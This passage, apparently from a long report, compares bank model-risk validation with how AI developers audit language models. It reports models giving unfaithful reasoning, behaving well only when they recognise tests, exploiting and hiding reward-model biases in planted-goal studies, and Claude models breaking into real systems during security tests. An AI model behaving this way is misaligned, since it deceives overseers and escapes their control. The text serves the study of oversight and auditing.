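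Gema and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailoring in the largest model from each family. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Giving it the reasoning as well as the question and answer raised the score by at most 0.02, and made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool. The study did not test loan documents, but if this pattern holds for them, an auditor would gain little from also reading the reasoning of an agent that gathers an applicant's file through tools.

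Hint experiments also test only for the cue that the researcher plants. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, such as a model that gives arguments for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a model could mention every hint and still leave out other influences.

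They accept that written reasoning has uses. On hard problems, a model may need to write down the steps to reach the answer, so the text is part of the computation. A monitor can also catch misconduct even if the reasoning reveals only some of it. An explanation of a particular decision must meet a higher standard, because the part it leaves out may have determined the decision.

### The case that current methods cannot work

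*Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a 2026 paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues from such findings that existing methods cannot meet financial regulators' demands for explanation when a language model makes the decision. Its reasons are that exact SHAP requires too much computation, LIME gives different rankings on repeated runs, and written reasoning is unfaithful.

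Exact SHAP is impractical for a long prompt because it has to consider every set of tokens, and a prompt of 500 tokens has about $10^{150}$ of them. But exact calculation is also impractical for many credit models, and lenders already use shortcuts. They also don't need a separate share for every token, because they can treat a whole entry in the file, such as "card utilization: 95 percent", as one unit.

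AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, did this for four small language models that predicted loan repayment and two other financial outcomes. The 21 input variables form about two million possible sets, but the researchers sampled four random orders and used five reference cases, so they needed only about 440 calls to the language model per applicant. A lender who grouped the variables under eight reasons would have 256 sets and could try them all.

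A calculation that takes little computing can still be inaccurate. Four random orders leave sampling error, and the five reference cases were cluster centres instead of real people. Hwang and colleagues found that a similar shortcut made explanations more stable but often changed the top reasons. Free text is harder still, because nobody has defined in advance which phrases in a bank statement or letter belong to one reason. LIME's instability is a reason to test LIME or use another method, but it is not evidence about other methods.

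The argument about unfaithful reasoning is stronger. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the source of the bias, and the finding that models acknowledged reward exploitation less than 2 percent of the time. The newer acknowledgment rates of 40 to 90 percent are higher, but they come from exam questions, not loan decisions. Even at 90 percent, one in ten affected decisions would have an incomplete explanation, and US law requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons for every rejection.

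A lender therefore cannot safely copy a model's written reasoning into an adverse action notice. It could instead ignore that text, change one entry in the file at a time and have the model score the file again after each change. The paper does not show that this would fail. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no current method is reliable enough to use without validation, which is consistent with one of its recommendations, to limit deployment to what current methods can explain.

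### A plausible reason and the reason used

A rejection notice must give reasons that the credit model used, and these may differ from the reasons that seem sensible. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used SHAP to compare how three language models and LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, predicted loan repayment. A higher interest rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment in the language models, as most people would expect, but raised it in LightGBM. Someone explaining a LightGBM rejection from general knowledge could therefore list a high interest rate as a reason when it had counted in the applicant's favour.

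The same distinction applies to a language model's account of itself, as long as someone can independently test what influenced the answer, for instance by planting a hint or changing activations. Researchers often assume the account is accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it labeled 217 as relying on the reasoning being a true record of the model's computation.

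Circuit tracing has shown that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but the tracing had found that it used separate paths. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the tracing indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

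## Observed practice: how banks and AI developers check models

Banks sometimes have to decide whether to use a credit model that nobody can fully explain, and AI developers face that decision with every language model they release. Neither relies on explanations alone. Banks have an established routine for checking models, much of which involves comparing predictions with what borrowers later did. AI developers have started to adopt parts of this routine, but they have almost no outcomes to compare with predictions for the harms they fear most.

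### How banks validate a model

The current US routine dates from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and OCC issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, from credit scores to forecasts of trading losses. Its central principle is "effective challenge", meaning that informed people examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need a reason to look for faults, so they should generally not have built the model or have a stake in its approval. They also need the skill to find faults and enough authority to make developers respond. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest looking for cases in which validation changed a model as evidence of that authority.

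Validation has three core elements:

- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the model's design, data, assumptions and choice of variables. They also change the inputs, sometimes to extreme values, to find out where the model becomes unreliable.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check that the data and code still work as intended, compare the model with alternatives, and track how often staff override it. If the overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision.
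- Outcomes analysis: they compare predictions with what happened.

If validators find serious faults, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until developers fix them.

Banks have adapted this routine to machine learning. FinRegLab reports that some make their developers build a traditional model as well, so that validators can judge whether the complex model improves on it enough to justify the complexity. Many banks also let validators comment while the model is still being designed, because a late objection to the data could force developers to start again. This saves work but brings validators closer to decisions they later have to judge independently.

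Explanation tools mostly help validators assess a model's conceptual soundness. Besides Shapley values, validators commonly use partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input variable changes for everyone. Individual conditional expectation plots draw a separate line for each applicant. In the two-fact model from earlier, with the portfolio in which most people have neither problem, a delinquency raises the predicted risk by 13.2 percentage points on average. The individual lines show that the increase is 10 points for the 84 percent of people with low utilization and 30 points for the rest. A validator can then ask whether it makes sense for a delinquency to add more credit risk when utilization is high. A few banks also put the explanation tool itself through model validation.

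### The guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is the cover letter to the new version, which keeps the main ideas but gives banks more freedom.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
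| What effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and its data |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks of all sizes, with effort scaled to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

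The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats interpretability as one option among several. It says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in others. A validator could therefore support the case for a boosted-tree model by benchmarking it against other models, without computing Shapley values.

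The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons comes from separate rules and has not changed.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the most detailed official account of model checking in US banking. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, the models that are hardest to explain, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their own risk-management practices to decide what controls these systems need. In the same announcement, the OCC withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and said that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

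### Why outcomes matter most

A validator can test a credit model's predictions without understanding how the model made them. Suppose the model assigns loan $i$ a probability of default $p_i$, and $D$ borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the validator can compute

$$z = \frac{D - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 5 percent probability of default, it predicts 500 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 22. If 600 borrowers default, $z$ is 4.6, which chance alone would almost never produce, so something is wrong. If 510 default, the predictions were about right overall. Neither conclusion depends on whether the explanations for the predictions looked sensible.

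Defaults are not independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. The extra 100 defaults could therefore come from the economy rather than a fault in the model, so validators also check how the model ranked borrowers. If those it rated riskier still defaulted more often, the model may only need recalibrating.

The evidence also arrives fairly quickly. Many models predict default over two years, but a borrower who never makes a payment on a loan with monthly instalments will be 90 days overdue about four months after taking it out. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend "early warning" measures starting shortly after launch, followed by back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes over the full period. A bad model costs the lender money in the meantime, but the lender can absorb the losses and stop using it.

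This record has a gap because lenders don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Lenders therefore have no outcome to check for most of the people with a legal right to an explanation. A model can also perform well until conditions change, and the 2011 guidance warns that risk estimates may become too optimistic in good times. Banks examine a model's design partly for these reasons.

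### What financial firms say they do

Surveys suggest that many firms use explanation methods without fully understanding their AI systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 72 percent of firms used rankings of variable importance and 64 percent used SHAP. Only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 percent said they partly understood it.

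The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the latest edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. It covers 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86 percent of the firms used AI. Among those that completed the full survey, 94 percent had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, but only about half carried out ongoing monitoring and about half carried out periodic reviews, which are the checks that would reveal a model's deterioration.

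Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35 percent in 2024. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24 percent of firms claimed to understand these systems deeply, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Such a firm can still monitor outcomes, as the US guidance recommends for vendor models, but it can say little about whether the design is sound.

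The figures are self-reported, and the regulators caution against comparing years directly because the respondents and the survey's scope have changed. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a separate poll, in which 63 percent of 300 bank executives in 31 countries said they would consider a less transparent system that performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored that research.

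### Internal measurements in system cards

AI developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's capabilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's cards increasingly include measurements from inside the model. In an early experiment, reported in the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and some misaligned behaviour became more common. The model's good behaviour in tests therefore depended partly on its recognising them. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors.

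The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using interpretability tools to diagnose odd behaviour. During training, the model calculated that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48, the wrong answer that the training data rewarded. Learned features associated with panic were active while it alternated between the two answers. The model's score on the problem would not have shown this internal state. However, the underlying error was in the training data, and people could have found it there without interpretability.

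For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported the internal measurements of test awareness described earlier. These measurements changed how much Anthropic's researchers could trust a behavioural test, and sometimes helped them find a cause. They can't be used to set a pass mark, as a validator can do with a default rate, because nobody knows what level of internal test awareness would make a model unsafe.

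Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such evidence fits into a broader argument. It breaks the risk of misalignment down into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how Anthropic trained the models, and Anthropic's alignment tests.

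The combined value of these four lines of evidence depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a hidden goal 30 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If they always fail together, for example because the model conceals the goal whenever it detects signs of scrutiny, all four miss it 30 percent of the time. The bank guidance raises the same concern about models that rely on common assumptions.

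### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. By the bank regulators' standard, this is some evidence of effective challenge, though it led to a change in a report rather than in a model.

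The August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

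This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The finding matters for interpretability because a safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and developers would then need better evidence about the models' goals.

Monitoring can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that a gap in one of the company's safety classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months. A bank validator would treat this as a failure of process verification, the routine check that every component works as designed. Developers can find such a gap without interpreting the model's reasoning.

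On 15 October, Anthropic announced closer access for a METR team. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access" and compares the team's members to the resident examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now work on site with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

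The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their work. Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its judgement, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

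OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank examiners in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit.

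Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot refuse the examiner access. METR's position is closer to that of a bank's internal validator, who also depends on the institution for access. Validators can still be effective if managers choose to act on their findings. METR has the advantage on publication, because bank examination reports are generally confidential.

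### Counting incidents

Comparing predictions with outcomes is much harder for a frontier model. The most serious harm that developers fear is a catastrophe, which may never happen and which nobody could treat as one more data point if it did. If an event has probability $p$ in each independent trial, a clean record of $n$ trials supports the claim that $p$ is below a given level with 95 percent confidence only when

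$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly } n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million disaster-free uses under conditions in which one might occur. Most everyday conversations do not provide those conditions.

Less serious incidents provide some evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It noticed more relevant transcripts, including the fourth case, while collecting material for METR. Preparing for outside review therefore helped to uncover an incident before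 METR had read the files.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Having one version of Claude check others is efficient, but it is a weak form of independent challenge if the versions share blind spots.

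A separate incident occurred in testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately enabled and its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

These counts give very different rates depending on the denominator. Nine in 43 is about one in five, three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The incidents and the models also differ, but much of the spread comes from what share of the transcripts gave a model an opportunity to cause harm. A lender doesn't have this difficulty, because every loan is an opportunity to default. An AI developer first has to decide which situations count as opportunities, and it may leave out an important one.

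### Models with planted goals

Since real cases are rare, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal and asked teams to find it, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models learn partly from reward models, which score their answers during training. The researchers used invented documents to teach the model about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

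Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams received both the weights and the data, and the data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. Someone auditing a model whose goal emerged by accident would have no such documents.

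Later studies used AI agents as auditors to compare tools more directly. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent with interpretability tools but not the training data. The agent identified the goal in 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. The most effective way to elicit the fact was generally to write the beginning of an answer and let the model continue it. This requires no access to the model's internals, although tools that read the activations also helped.

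*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An auditing agent did best with tools that used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but did not make the agent more successful, because it did not use them well or could not separate the evidence from the noise. A bank's validators could similarly misread an accurate SHAP plot.

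Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Agents found it more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in those trained on examples of it, and training the models not to confess made the task harder. The detection rate for planted goals therefore can't be used as the rate for goals that arise naturally. Comparing tools is more useful, since they are all tested on the same models. Such comparisons should also include models with no planted goal, to measure how often auditors report a goal that isn't there.

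### Google DeepMind's practical tasks

Planted goals test whether an auditor reaches the right answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for judging interpretability in general by such results. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, did better than classifiers that used an autoencoder's learned features, especially on types of request that were not in the training data. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority as a result.

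*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case that researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. They should then try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and use a more elaborate method only if it does better. Under this approach, an explanation that looks convincing has no value unless it helps someone do the task.

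The approach gives interpretability researchers a record of outcomes, similar to a lender's record of defaults. They can count how many harmful requests a probe catches and misses across thousands of requests. They can judge the probe without knowing exactly what it detects, much as a validator can judge a boosted-tree model by which borrowers default. On complex credit models, the variables LIME chose did little better than random ones. Practical tests would have exposed this weakness without anyone having to agree on what a faithful explanation is.

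The stand-in task has to resemble the real problem, though. Harmful requests are common and people can label them, but nobody has a large set of confirmed cases in which a deployed model secretly worked towards its own goal. Researchers therefore plant goals in models or use other substitutes, and assume that real cases would look similar. Researchers who try to understand a model's mechanisms more fully hope to avoid that assumption, because an accurate account of how a model works could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. They still need to check that account, and practical tasks are one of the few ways to do it.
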